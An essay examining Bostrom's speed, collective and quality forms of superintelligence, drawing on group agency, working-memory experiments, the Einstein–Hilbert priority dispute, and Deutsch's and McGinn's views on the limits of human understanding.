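Companies make widespread mistakes in budgets, schedules and the choice of executives, which are a large part of running a company. Outsiders can often predict these mistakes. If companies greatly exceeded the best human strategists, newspaper columnists would not be able to find so many of their errors.

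### Three judges and a contract

Bostrom's other objection was that institutions "are not intellects", however well they perform. In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit offer a way to test this. They argue that an agent needs something like beliefs and goals, and the ability to act on its goals in light of its beliefs. Companies and courts seem to have all of these. List and Pettit use a well-known legal puzzle to show that "the court believes" can't just be shorthand for what most of the judges believe.

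Suppose three judges have to decide whether a builder owes a customer money. The builder is liable only if there was a valid contract (P) and the builder did what it prohibited (Q).

| | Was there a valid contract? (P) | Did the builder do what it prohibited? (Q) | Is the builder liable? (P and Q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge 2 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 3 | no | yes | no |
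| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each judge's views are consistent, but if the court decided all three questions by majority vote, it would contradict itself by accepting P, accepting Q and rejecting "P and Q".

The court could vote only on P and Q and then draw the logical conclusion, in which case the builder would have to pay, although two of the three judges think he shouldn't. Or it could vote only on whether he is liable, and he would owe nothing. The judges would then have no agreed reason for their decision, since most of them think there was a contract and most think he did what it prohibited.

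Other procedures share this problem with majority voting. In 2002 List and Pettit proved that no procedure for combining judgments on connected questions can meet four reasonable demands at once: work for any consistent opinions the members might hold, treat all members alike, settle every question by the same rule, and always give complete and consistent answers. A group that wants to be consistent therefore usually has to let its answers to some questions determine its answers to others. It can end up with a view that most of its members reject, so its views are not just a summary of theirs.

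This is a good argument that Apple is a different agent from its executives, as Kuipers says. But an agent can be very simple. One of List and Pettit's examples is a robot that sets fallen cylinders upright. An intellect presumably has to do more, including combining what it knows and noticing when its beliefs conflict. The court can do this, but only because one judge notices the contradiction and points it out to the others.

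The institutions with the broadest knowledge are also the least like agents. The scientific community has no procedure for deciding what it believes, so researchers in two fields can hold incompatible views for decades without having to reconcile them. A market has no goals of its own, although its traders do. A company such as Boeing has goals and a way of making decisions, but it has very little knowledge of subjects far from its business, such as malaria.

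If networked computers can form an intellect and networked people can't, the reason may be that people exchange information so slowly. Around 200 million nerve fibers join the two halves of a human brain. Christophe Coupé and colleagues (2019), in *Different Languages, Similar Encoding Efficiency*, found that speakers of 17 languages convey only about 39 bits of information per second. A computer can send a copy of its entire memory to another computer, but an engineer who retires after 40 years can pass on only a small part of what she knows. (Kim Peek was born without those fibers and was plainly one person, so this can't be the whole explanation.)

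If slow communication is the main obstacle, an institution differs from an intellect only in degree. In his 2014 book, Bostrom accepts that a group could become a single mind if its members were connected closely enough. A reader of AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent?* argues that clever organization could be enough, because many human-level minds could together emulate a greater one. Nobody has shown that this is impossible, but no existing company works that way.

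### A planet with a million times as many people

The article calls corporations superintelligent only in a limited sense. AISafety.info explains that they come closest to collective superintelligence, a term Bostrom reserves for systems much more powerful than any present human group.

In his 2014 book, Bostrom imagines a planet called MegaEarth, which has our communications technology and a million times our population. Earth had about 7 billion people at the time, so MegaEarth would have 7 quadrillion. If a scientist as brilliant as Newton or Einstein is born once for every 10 billion people, MegaEarth would have 700,000 of them. Bostrom expects them to produce new ideas and technologies extremely quickly, and he counts MegaEarth's civilization as a collective superintelligence.

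This fits poorly with what he wrote in 1998. MegaEarth is no more an intellect than Earth is, and having a conversation with its scientific community would be no easier. If MegaEarth qualifies, our own institutions fall short because they aren't powerful enough, not because they are the wrong kind of thing.

Bostrom measures collective superintelligence against the institutions of the early 21st century. The world's population has grown at least a thousandfold since the Pleistocene, which ended about 12,000 years ago. He thinks this growth alone might bring modern humanity close to superintelligence by Pleistocene standards, even without counting writing and printing. Someone who calls today's scientific community superintelligent may therefore just be using an older baseline. Bostrom presumably chose the present because he wanted a term for something that would transform today's world, which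 already includes companies like Boeing.

How far MegaEarth would surpass Earth depends on how much each additional person contributes. Its population is a million times larger, which is about 20 doublings. If each doubling made scientific progress 50% faster, MegaEarth's science would advance about 3,300 times as fast as ours (1.5²⁰). If each doubling made it only 10% faster, the figure would be less than seven (1.1²⁰). Nobody knows which is closer to the truth. General relativity only needs to be discovered once, so many of MegaEarth's 700,000 Einsteins might spend years on work that someone else was about to publish.

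MegaEarth's smartest inhabitant would be less remarkable than the planet's population suggests. A population a million times as large as Earth's would raise the top score by slightly less than two standard deviations, or about 28 IQ points, if ability follows a normal distribution that far out, which is doubtful. MegaEarth's chess champion would very probably beat Magnus Carlsen but would probably still lose to the chess engine Stockfish.

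## What would it take to think better in kind, and not only faster?

Bostrom's 2014 book defines a quality superintelligence as a system "at least as fast as a human mind and vastly qualitatively smarter". Such a system would think differently from Einstein, whereas MegaEarth's 700,000 Einsteins would think in much the same way as the one on Earth.

Some readers have rightly complained that this definition is circular. Someone who doesn't already know what makes one mind qualitatively smarter than another learns nothing from it. One suggested repair is to say that the system can solve vastly more complex problems, but then "complex" needs a definition, and defining complex problems as the ones that need a smarter mind would be circular again. Bostrom himself calls the concept murky.

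His examples suggest a more usable test. One mind is better in kind than another if it can do intellectual work that the other can't do in practice, no matter how much faster the other gets or how many helpers it has.

The definition needs the words "in practice" because a person with endless time and paper could carry out any computer program by hand, including a superintelligent one. It therefore has to count only as much help as someone could really supply. Bostrom thinks physics allows minds at least a million times as fast as a human brain, so allowing a millionfold speedup seems generous but fair.

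He expects the hardest problems for a collective to be those whose parts all depend on one another, with no way to check one step before taking the next. Designing an airliner is not like this, because engineers can test a wing before anyone has built the fuselage. Writing a great novel may be. Marcel Proust wrote much of *In Search of Lost Time* alone in a cork-lined bedroom, and Bostrom doubts that an office building full of hacks could produce its equal. They could draft a chapter each, but the ending depends on small details from thousands of pages earlier, and nobody could tell whether those details were right until the ending existed. (The Homeric epics came out of a long oral tradition, so groups can produce great literature, though some of the contributors may have been geniuses.)

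### The fast dog

The best-known argument that speed is not enough is in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), by the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. He calls a human-like mind that merely runs faster "weakly superhuman". Such a mind would still be formidable. Vinge imagines a prisoner who thinks a million times as fast as his jailers, so one of their weeks gives him about 19,000 years to plan what to say to them.

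Vinge says "strong superhumanity" would be more than faster thinking. He asks the reader to imagine speeding up a dog's mind enormously: "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" He adds that the result might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind first.

A dog with a thousand years to think would almost certainly never arrive at the concept of a prime number, because it has no language in which to build it. A million other dogs would not help. Dogs and people therefore seem to differ in kind, as the definition requires, and not only in speed. But this doesn't show that anything could exceed people as people exceed dogs, and Vinge admits that it is hard to say what strong superhumanity would be like.

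Bostrom similarly compares people with other animals, and tries to rule out speed and numbers as explanations for why people are more intelligent. A sperm whale's brain is about five times the size of a human's, so he doubts that people have more raw computing power than every other animal. Many distinctively human abilities are highly developed even in small, isolated bands of hunter-gatherers, while ants lack them despite living in large, well-ordered societies. Chimpanzees and dolphins don't acquire them even with intensive training by people. He concludes that much of the difference comes from specific features of the human brain, and says a quality superintelligence would surpass people by at least as much as people surpass these animals.

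However, size is a poor measure of a brain's power. An elephant's brain has about three times as many neurons as a human's, but its cerebral cortex, which handles most of what people call thinking, has about a third as many. Hunter-gatherer bands are also an imperfect test because, as Bostrom notes, their language and tools may have come from a much larger population. Some researchers think that culture explains most of the gap between people and other apes.

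### Talents that no human has

People with congenital amusia can't hum or recognize a simple tune, though they are normal in most other ways. Their general intelligence doesn't make up for the deficit. Someone with amusia could learn to identify "Happy Birthday" from the sheet music, but still wouldn't hear a wrong note as other people do. Bostrom infers that some abilities need specialized brain circuits as well as plenty of processing power.

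If everyone had amusia, nobody would know anything was missing. Physicists could describe the frequencies of a violin string without suspecting that a mind might recognize a melody in them. There may be abilities that no human brain has, some far more useful than an ear for music.

Vision gives some idea of what such an ability might be like. Recognizing a friend across a busy street takes far more computation than a textbook geometry problem, but it feels effortless because a large part of the brain specializes in seeing. Nobody has comparable circuits for engineering, programming or business strategy. Bostrom suggests that an artificial mind could have them. Such a mind might notice a flaw in a million lines of code as quickly as people notice that a face has three eyes.

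Amusia is good evidence that a person can lack a useful talent and still be generally intelligent, but weaker evidence that humanity lacks any talent as important as language. Evolution favored abilities that helped our ancestors survive, which probably did not include an intuition for quantum mechanics, so some gaps seem likely. But practice can fill gaps. A chess grandmaster sees a good move at a glance, using brain circuits that evolved for something else.

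Bostrom speculates that people have made slow progress on the great questions of philosophy because the human cortex is unsuited to the work, so that even the most celebrated philosophers are barely capable of it. This is hard to assess, because progress would also look slow if some of the questions had no answers, or if people stopped calling a question philosophical once somebody had answered it.

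*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues against treating intelligence as a single linear quantity, and predicts that even the most capable AI systems will sometimes fail at seemingly obvious tasks. Such a system might do one thing that no person could ever do and still lack the breadth of a superintelligence.

### Four variables at once

A mind could also be better in kind by having more of something people already have. One candidate is the number of things it can consider together. Even after all his practice with digits, Steve Faloon could hold only three or four units in short-term memory, and *The Magical Mystery Four* gives a similar limit of three to five meaningful items for young adults.

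This limit matters little for a shopping list, which anyone can write down, but it matters more when the effect of each item depends on all the others. The psychologist Graeme Halford and three colleagues tested such cases in *How many variables can humans process?* (2005). Their 30 participants were academic staff and graduate students experienced with this type of data. Each problem showed a bar chart of invented data on an everyday topic, such as cakes, and participants had to choose the wording that described it correctly.

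For example, people might prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, and the preference might be stronger for carrot cake than for chocolate cake. This is a two-way interaction, because the effect of freezing depends on the flavor. If that difference between flavors is greater for cakes with icing, the interaction is three-way. A fourth variable could be whether the cake is low in fat. Each variable has two values, so a complete chart needs 8 bars for three variables, 16 for four and 32 for five.

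Problems with more variables might have been harder only because they were longer, so the researchers compared each three-way problem with a pair of two-way problems that had about as much text and as many bars. They did the same for four-way and three-way problems. People were significantly slower and less accurate with four variables than with three. With five, they did no better than chance. Their confidence also fell, according to a statement from the University of Queensland (2005), where Halford worked.

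An elderly patient may well take five drugs. If the effect of each depended on all the others, her doctor would face a problem that experienced researchers could not solve when it was about cake. In practice, doctors check the drugs in pairs, or stop one and see what happens. A computer could store the results for all 1,048,576 combinations of 20 drugs and pick the best, but the doctor would have to take its answer on trust. *The Flatland Fallacy* attributes over-simple theories to people's inability to reason in more than a few dimensions.

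The experiment used one kind of task, designed to be hard to break into parts. Most real problems are easier to break up, and an expert may learn to see several variables as a single familiar pattern, as Faloon did with running times. A mind that could handle eight variables would have a decisive advantage only on problems where neither method works.

In those cases, a second person may not help much. Two people who can each handle four variables can't split an eight-way interaction between them. One of them could describe the pattern in the first four variables for each of the 16 possible settings of the last four. But somebody would then have to compare 16 four-way patterns, which is no easier than the original problem.

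### Thirty-nine bits a second

Two people who could share their thoughts directly might manage this comparison together, but people have to talk. Coupé and his colleagues' figure of 39 bits a second comes from recordings of ten native speakers of each language reading 15 short texts aloud. CNRS's *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates* (2019) explains that the researchers multiplied the number of syllables per second by the average information in each syllable. A syllable carries five bits if guessing it is as hard as choosing among 32 equally likely syllables, and eight bits if it is as hard as choosing among 256. People speak more slowly in the languages whose syllables carry more information.

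At this rate, a person who talked without a break for eight hours would convey about 1.1 million bits. A fast home internet connection can carry that in a thousandth of a second. If each of the fibers that join the two halves of a brain carried only one bit a second, together they would carry about five million times as much as speech.

These bits measure how hard the syllables are to predict, not how much the listener learns. "It's malignant" is a few syllables, but it can tell a surgeon a great deal because she already knows what follows from it. Speech works well between people who share most of their knowledge, but badly for a new idea whose missing parts the listener can't fill in.

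The structure of language may make this worse. Futrell and Hahn (2025), in *Linguistic structure from a bottleneck on sequential information processing*, simulated codes that limit how much information the earlier part of a message carries about the later part. These codes broke messages into nearly independent features and expressed each one separately, much as words and phrases do. Real languages also scored low on this measure. If such a bottleneck shaped human language, then language is best suited to ideas that can be divided into separate parts, which an eight-way interaction cannot be. This would handicap groups rather than individual minds, and computers that shared an internal format could avoid it by transmitting the whole idea at once.

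### Learning from fewer examples

A better thinker might also need less evidence to reach the same conclusion. A yes-or-no answer can at best cut the remaining possibilities in half, so a perfect player of twenty questions can pick out one object from 2²⁰, or 1,048,576. People do worse because they forget answers, ask questions that split the possibilities unevenly, or never think of the right possibility.

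Speed can't easily replace this advantage. Suppose each experiment takes a month and depends on the result of the one before. A mind that needs 20 experiments will finish in less than two years, while one that needs 2,000 will take about 167 years, even if it thinks a million times as fast. Adding helpers won't shorten that time unless they can find experiments to run at the same time.

It is hard to measure how far scientists fall short of the ideal, because nobody can list every possible theory in advance. Language learning gives a rough idea of how much learners can differ. A child has heard perhaps 100 million words by the age of 13, while large language models train on trillions. The comparison is a little unfair to the models, which learn many more facts than the child and start without a brain that evolution has prepared for language. Even so, the models need at least ten thousand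 times as many words as the child, and there is no obvious reason why the child should be close to the best possible learner.

### Knowing what to ignore

Better judgment about which options to explore may be the most important mechanism, and it is the easiest to quantify. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps to solve, and a thinker sees ten plausible options at each step, which gives 10²⁰ possible paths. A second thinker can tell at a glance that only three of the ten options are worth considering, which leaves 3²⁰ paths, or about 3.5 billion. If both check a million paths a second, the first needs about 3.2 million years to check every path, and the second needs about 58 minutes.

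| Steps in the problem | Ten options per step | Ten options, a million times faster | Three options per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.8 hours | 0.01 seconds | 0.06 seconds |
| 20 | 3.2 million years | 3.2 years | 58 minutes |
| 30 | 32 quadrillion years | 32 billion years | 6.5 years |

The fast thinker beats the one with good judgment on the shortest problem, but speed soon stops being enough as problems get longer. Each extra step multiplies the fast thinker's work by ten, so a millionfold speedup lets it handle only six more steps in the same time, and a million helpers add at most another six. With both, it could finish the 20-step problem in 100 seconds, but the 30-step problem would still take 32,000 years.

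So a difference of degree in judgment can produce a difference in kind in what a mind can do. By the definition above, the second thinker is better in kind on the 30-step problem, though it uses the same judgment on shorter ones.

This holds only if the thinker gets no feedback until the end. If the first thinker could check each step separately, as with a combination lock that clicks at every correct digit, it would need at most 200 checks for 20 steps. Bostrom was therefore right to pick out problems that people can't verify one step at a time.

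The second thinker's judgment also has to be very reliable. If the right option is among its three favorites 90% of the time, it will stay on the right path for all 20 steps only 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). If that figure is 99%, it will succeed 82% of the time. Even a 12% chance of success in 58 minutes compares well with a search that takes 3.2 million years, but a thinker who is too quick to dismiss strange ideas could easily miss the only path that works.

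AlphaZero defeated Stockfish while examining about one position for every 900 that Stockfish examined, which shows that good judgment can beat speed. But AlphaZero acquired that judgment by playing an enormous number of practice games very quickly, so speed can sometimes produce quality.

Bostrom writes that a superintelligence of any of his three forms could eventually develop the technology to create the others. Wilks asks why vastly faster intelligence should lead to leaps in quality if the two are independent, and says that faster processors have not by themselves made AI better. He is right that speed isn't enough by itself, since a dog that thought much faster would still not reason like a human. But Bostrom is talking about what a fast mind could build. A fast mind capable of AI research could do centuries of it in a short time, and might then design a mind better than itself.

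### Could ten thousand physicists have replaced Einstein?

Judgment may already differ this much among people. AISafety.info suggests that ten thousand average physicists working together would probably have failed to invent general relativity, because Einstein "was thinking on a qualitatively higher level".

One reason to doubt this is that someone besides Einstein nearly discovered general relativity. The theory explains gravity as the curvature of space and time, and its field equations relate that curvature to matter and energy. Einstein worked on it from 1907 to 1915. The mathematician David Hilbert began serious work on gravitation only in mid-1915, and Einstein visited him in Göttingen that summer. On 20 November, Hilbert presented a paper to the Göttingen Academy that, in its published form, contains essentially the same equations. Einstein presented his final version five days later.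 For decades, the accepted view was that Hilbert had found the equations first.

Then the historian Leo Corry came across printer's proofs of Hilbert's paper, stamped 6 December 1915. Renn and Stachel (2007), who had analyzed the proofs with Corry, report that they lack the explicit field equations and that their theory is in many ways closer to Einstein's earlier attempts than to general relativity. Hilbert still thought he needed four extra equations that hold only in special coordinate systems, whereas the equations of general relativity take the same form in every coordinate system. According to *Was Einstein a Lone Genius?* (2023), Hilbert revised his paper after reading Einstein's, and added a reference to Einstein's paper, before publishing his own in March 1916.

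*On The Hilbert-Einstein Priority Dispute* disputes this, arguing that the proofs prove nothing about who came first because someone has cut a third of a sheet from them. The missing piece may have contained the equations. But the four extra equations are in the part that survives, so Hilbert's theory was still not quite the same as Einstein's.

Hilbert was one of the greatest mathematicians alive, and he had Einstein's work to start from. *Did Einstein "Nostrify" Hilbert's Final Form of the Field Equations* (2014) concludes that Hilbert needed Einstein's papers from 1914 and from 4 November 1915. ("Nostrify" means to make something one's own, which Einstein privately accused Hilbert of doing.) Einstein had already realized that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, and that the geometry of space and time should replace Newton's gravitational force. He had ruled out most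 of the options, which left a search short enough for another first-rate mind to nearly finish in a few months.

Other able physicists had started from different ideas and reached different theories. Gunnar Nordström's theory of 1913 was simpler than general relativity, and good enough for Einstein to spend time on its equations. But it wrongly predicted that gravity would not bend light, and Nordström gradually accepted Einstein's theory.

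Scientists have often made the same discovery independently. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 such discoveries, including calculus (Newton and Leibniz) and natural selection (Darwin and Wallace). Even when only one person made a discovery, others might have made it soon afterward. Suppose many scientists each have a small, independent chance of making a discovery in a given decade, and that on average one of them makes it. Then 37% of the time nobody will make it, 37% of the time exactly one person will, and 26% of the time two or more will. Discoveries made by one person would outnumber those made by several, even though no scientist was indispensable.

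But most of the people in the famous cases were exceptional, so these cases mainly show that one genius can often replace another. The structure of DNA may be a better example of what ordinary scientists can do. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* points out that James Watson and Francis Crick were racing other researchers, and thinks anyone with basic competence and the right tools could have found the answer within a few months. That seems too strong, because Linus Pauling, perhaps the best chemist in the world, published an incorrect structure in early 1953, with three strands instead of two.

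Whether the claim about Einstein is right depends on what "ten thousand average physicists" means. If it means ten thousand physicists chosen at random, the group would contain some outstanding ones, the best nearly four standard deviations above the average for the profession. In 1900 the world had only about a thousand academic physicists, yet the profession produced Einstein. Ten times as many would probably have found general relativity, perhaps sooner.

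If all ten thousand are exactly average, AISafety.info is more likely to be right, at least about 1915. They could have checked a great many candidate equations, but somebody first had to think of explaining gravity through geometry. Given longer, they might not have needed that idea. In the early 1960s Richard Feynman showed how physicists who knew quantum field theory, but had never heard of Einstein's theory, could arrive at its equations by treating gravity as a force carried by particles. Feynman, like Hilbert, was not average, and he knew the answer in advance. But by then many physicists were learning the methods he used in graduate school, so with an extra fifty years the ten thousand might have reached the equations without Einstein's judgment.

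## Could people with enough time and paper reach whatever a smarter mind could?

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, thinks that people with enough time could reach general relativity and every other idea that any mind could have. If he is right, a superintelligence could surpass people only in speed and memory.

### Deutsch's argument

The core of the argument takes up only a few lines of *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (Deutsch, 2019). Spelled out, it has five steps:

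1. A universal computer can run any program, given enough time and memory.
2. The human brain is a universal computer.
3. All thinking is computation.
4. A human brain can therefore think anything that another mind can, unless it runs out of time or memory.
5. Technology can give people more of both.

In *David Deutsch*, an interview by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Deutsch considers the objection that some concepts might need special hardware. The astronomer Martin Rees has suggested that aliens might understand things as far beyond us as quantum mechanics is beyond apes. Deutsch replies that any special part of a brain only receives signals and sends out others, and that an artificial device could compute the same signals. A person born without the circuits for love could therefore have them fitted and fall in love.

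Deutsch also thinks people create explanations by guessing and criticizing their guesses, and that this method can lead anywhere. Evolution has to move in small steps, each of which must leave a living animal, but an engineer can imagine an airplane with paper wings and reject it without building one. In *The Deutsch Files III* (Naval, 2024), he agrees that this is what being universal means: "We can get to any idea."

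### What Turing proved

Alan Turing introduced the idea of a universal computer in a 1936 paper. A Turing machine is an imaginary device that reads and writes symbols on a paper tape, one square at a time, by following a fixed table of rules. A typical rule is "if you are in state 4 and see a 1, change it to a 0, move one square right and go to state 7". Turing showed that a single machine can do the work of all the others. With another machine's table written on its tape, this universal machine repeatedly looks up the rule that applies and carries it out, as a patient person with a pencil could also do.

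The result is about work that requires no understanding. Turing wanted to describe what a clerk could calculate by rote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* explains that such methods consist of a finite number of exact instructions and demand "no insight, intuition, or ingenuity". The entry also points out that Turing proved only that his universal machine could imitate any Turing machine, not any machine whatsoever, as is commonly believed. Deutsch proposed the separate principle that a computer can simulate any physical object, such as a brain, in 1985, and says he has proved that it follows from quantum theory.

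Even if a computer can simulate any brain, people would still have to get hold of the smarter mind's program, and running it would have to give them that mind's understanding.

A universal machine runs whatever program is on its tape, but it doesn't write the program. A program only 125 characters long is one of about 10³⁰¹ possibilities, so nobody could find a long one by trying them all. Deutsch would say that people don't search blindly, because a good explanation lets them skip most of the possibilities. But nobody knows how people come up with explanations, so nobody knows whether there are some they would never think of. Deutsch says himself that we can't prove anything about artificial general intelligence without a theory of it. The claim that human guesses can reach any idea is a conjecture too. (He might not mind, since he thinks all knowledge is conjecture.)

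### A clerk with a very long program

Suppose a clerk had the program of a brilliant mind and worked through it on paper at one step a second. A trillion steps would take about 31,700 years. A laptop can do them in a few minutes. By one common rough estimate, a human brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ steps a second, so the clerk would need about 32 million years to simulate one second of thought.

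A clerk who worked a million times as fast would need 32 years. A million such clerks would need about 17 minutes, if they could divide the work perfectly. No real office could do this, but Deutsch's claim is about what is possible in principle, so slowness is not an objection to it.

Limited memory may be harder to overcome. One commenter in *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI*, an online discussion of his views, argues that a finite memory limits which theories a person can entertain, so a difference in the amount of memory becomes a difference in kind. Paper can store the symbols, but it doesn't let anyone consider them all at once. The researchers trying to interpret five-variable charts about cake failed even with the charts in front of them.

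The clerk might also finish the simulation without understanding any of it. In 1948 Turing described a "paper machine" for playing chess, a set of written instructions for a person to follow. That person could play a decent game without knowing what chess was. The philosopher John Searle used the same idea in his 1980 Chinese room thought experiment, in which he imagined himself locked in a room, using a rulebook to answer notes in Chinese. The people outside would think they were corresponding with a Chinese speaker, even though Searle wouldn't understand any of the notes.

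Searle concluded that running a program can never be enough for understanding. Many philosophers disagree, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* sets out their replies. Some think the whole system of man, rulebook and notes understands Chinese. Others think running the program creates a new mind, separate from the man's. Even if one of these replies is right, the man himself still doesn't understand Chinese, though a few critics think he might. People who simulated a superintelligence by hand would likewise get its answers but not its insight, though the simulation might create a mind that had that insight.

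Deutsch can avoid this problem by having technology change the person's own brain. He told Patel that even an ape could have a fully human intellect if someone made intricate enough changes to its neurons, though he thinks trying this would be highly immoral. But an ape that could discuss quantum mechanics after such an operation doesn't show that apes can understand quantum mechanics. By the same standard, a person who would need a similar operation to follow a superintelligence's thoughts can't follow them now.

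Patel asked Deutsch whether the more than one-fifth of American adults who scored at the lowest level of a national literacy survey could all have invented quantum computing. Deutsch answered that their hardware doesn't prevent it, except in cases of something like brain damage. He compared them to a friend who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to learn. Patel objected that identical twins who grow up in different families have very similar IQs. Deutsch replied that such studies can't control for everything, and that some unnoticed trait the twins share might affect how adults treat them. This is possible, but nobody has found a trait that would explain so much of the similarity. Even if Deutsch is right, his claim is roughly that these people could have done it after a completely different life, which tells us little about what people can do in practice.

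### Are some truths closed to us?

The philosopher Colin McGinn thinks some truths may be permanently out of human reach. In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (McGinn, 1989), he calls a mind "cognitively closed" to a theory if its ways of forming concepts can never lead to an understanding of it. Monkeys are presumably closed to the theory of electrons, although electrons are just as real for them as for us. McGinn sees no reason to expect human minds to be open to everything, because they are biological organs and every organ has limits.

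He imagines a mind that can form ideas only by copying what it has perceived. It would see water boil and ice melt, and might well wonder why, but it could never form the idea of an atom, so the physical world would always seem mysterious to it. Young children, too, can often understand a question without being able to understand the answer.

McGinn thinks people are in the same position with consciousness. Some property of the brain must explain how it produces experience, but looking inward reveals only the experience, and looking at the brain reveals only more neurons. He adds that a full theory of consciousness would explain how the brain of a bat, which finds its way by echoes, produces the bat's experiences. People would have to know what those experiences are like to understand the theory, and they can't, so the theory must be beyond them.

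Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, object that McGinn confuses having a true theory of something with finding it intuitive. People can have a true theory that they don't find intuitive. Physicists, for example, use quantum mechanics to make extremely accurate predictions but still argue about what it means. Scientists might one day have a correct theory of bat experience that leaves everyone just as baffled about what it is like to be a bat. McGinn's evidence is mostly about bafflement, so it doesn't show that such a theory is out of reach.

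In another paper, Boudry and colleagues point out that people don't have to think unaided, because they have writing, mathematics, instruments and one another, and can combine these in endless new ways. Anyone who calls a problem a permanent mystery should therefore have to show that no such combination would help. This is a lot to ask, since nobody can list tools that don't exist yet. But past failures of such claims give some reason for caution. John Locke thought the true science of matter was beyond human reach, and McGinn admits that Locke seems to have been wrong.

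The critics' distinction leaves plenty of room for a better kind of mind. *The end of inquiry?* asks whether the end of science would feel like hitting a brick wall or slowly getting bogged down in a swamp. McGinn's argument requires an absolute limit, but the case for quality superintelligence requires only that progress bog down, because such a mind only has to do things that people can't do in practice. If people can use a theory only by trusting the equations, a mind that found it as intuitive as the path of a thrown ball would have a large advantage in deciding what to try next.

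### Children, chimpanzees and culture

McGinn uses monkeys, and Vinge a fast dog, to help us imagine a mind that exceeds people as people exceed animals. The comparison is misleading if our advantage over animals comes mostly from what people learn from one another rather than from how well each person thinks.

In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same set of tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. The physical tasks included finding a hidden reward, judging which of two amounts was larger and choosing a suitable tool. The children and the chimpanzees both got about 68% right, and the orangutans 59%. The social tasks included following someone's gaze and copying a demonstrated solution. The children got 74% of these right, and both kinds of ape about 35%. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the apes, because they had to learn from and communicate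 with a member of another species. The children showed no general superiority that would explain why people, unlike chimpanzees, went on to build telescopes.

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that human success rests on this talent for learning from others. Each generation inherits what earlier ones worked out, adds a little and passes it on, until people depend on techniques that none of them could have invented alone. In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills ran out of supplies in the Australian interior, where the Yandruwandha people lived comfortably. The explorers saw them eating cakes made from a fern called nardoo and made their own. They had the same kind of brain as the Yandruwandha but had not learned their full method of preparing nardoo, and they apparently skipped some of the steps that make it safe. They ate plenty of it, wasted away and died.

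Deutsch's account of prehistory fits this, although he disagrees with Henrich about much else. He notes that people capable of creative thought made almost no progress for hundreds of thousands of years. He infers that human brains evolved to preserve culture rather than to innovate, and that early societies harshly suppressed new ideas. Whatever the reason, much the same brains later produced modern science, so the size of an achievement is a poor guide to how good the brain behind it is.

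Still, differences between ape and human brains must explain why apes don't acquire human culture when they have the chance. In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg began raising a young chimpanzee, Gua, alongside their baby son Donald. Gua never learned to speak, though Donald started copying her food calls.

The gap between apes and people comes partly from differences between their brains and partly from knowledge people have accumulated over thousands of generations. A small improvement in social learning may have started that accumulation. If so, a smarter mind would not repeat the jump, because people already have cumulative culture. This considerably weakens the inference from the gap between apes and people to a similar gap between people and a smarter mind. It doesn't affect the arguments from limited memory and from better judgment in long searches, which don't rely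 on comparisons with animals.

It also suggests a different way to surpass people. A commenter on *Superintelligence 8*, study notes on a later chapter of Bostrom's book, wonders why general intelligence gets the credit if better transmission of culture made people powerful, and suggests that further improvements, such as more bandwidth, better languages and better storage, might be very powerful too. Computers already have some of these. Burke would probably have lived if a Yandruwandha cook could have copied her memory into his head.

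The same notes quote an objection from the computer scientist Ernest Davis. Bostrom emphasizes that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave people enormous power over the world. Davis replies that the much larger increases earlier in evolution had no such effect. An elephant's brain weighs about ten thousand times as much as a mouse's, and elephants are probably cleverer, but they don't rule over mice. Davis asks whether a superintelligence might be to us as an elephant is to a mouse.

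This is a good objection to the assumption that more intelligence always brings proportionally more power. But it doesn't show that the next increase would bring little, because the threefold increase from chimpanzees to people brought a great deal. The relationship between intelligence and power seems very uneven, and nobody knows how it continues above the human level. Superintelligence is also defined by intellectual performance, so a mind that far outperformed every scientist and diplomat would qualify even if it had no more power than an ordinary person.

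### Direct and indirect reach

Bostrom's distinction between direct and indirect reach helps show what Deutsch's argument gets right. An intellect's direct reach covers the problems it can solve as it is. Its indirect reach also includes the problems it could solve by first building something better suited to them.

Speed, collective and quality superintelligences differ in direct reach. *Superintelligence 5* suggests that a fast mind can do anything a comparable group can, by doing each member's share in turn. The group can't match the fast mind on tasks whose steps must be done in order. The group does have a greater variety of knowledge and approaches, but according to the notes, one fast mind could try different approaches at different times. A quality superintelligence might be able to hold eight interacting variables in mind at once, which the other two may be unable to do.

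Speed, collective and quality superintelligence have the same indirect reach, because each could eventually build the others. A large enough collective could do the same research as a fast mind, but more slowly, and a quality superintelligence could design faster chips.

Bostrom adds that people belong in the same group, provided that we can eventually create some form of superintelligence. If so, Deutsch may be right that people can eventually reach any idea, by building whatever tools or minds they need. Apes can't, because somebody else would have to do the building, and this would be an important difference between apes and people. But whether something is a quality superintelligence depends on its direct reach, so being able to build a smarter mind doesn't make people quality superintelligences themselves.

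Indirect reach also doesn't measure how long something takes. A superintelligence of one form could probably build the other forms much sooner than we could build any of them. If people working with paper would need thousands of years to find a cure, it would come too late for a patient with six months to live.

### Tasks with a ceiling

Extra intelligence makes little difference on tasks that people already do about as well as possible, such as tic-tac-toe. Other limits are mathematical. Turing proved that no Turing machine can tell, for every formula in standard logic, whether the formula is provable, so a superintelligence running on an ordinary computer couldn't do it either.

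Physics sets limits too. Vlerick and Boudry give the example of light from beyond the edge of the visible universe, which no observer here can see. They add that if some natural processes are truly random, even a godlike mind could not predict their outcomes. According to the standard interpretation of quantum mechanics, the moment a radioactive atom decays is truly random.

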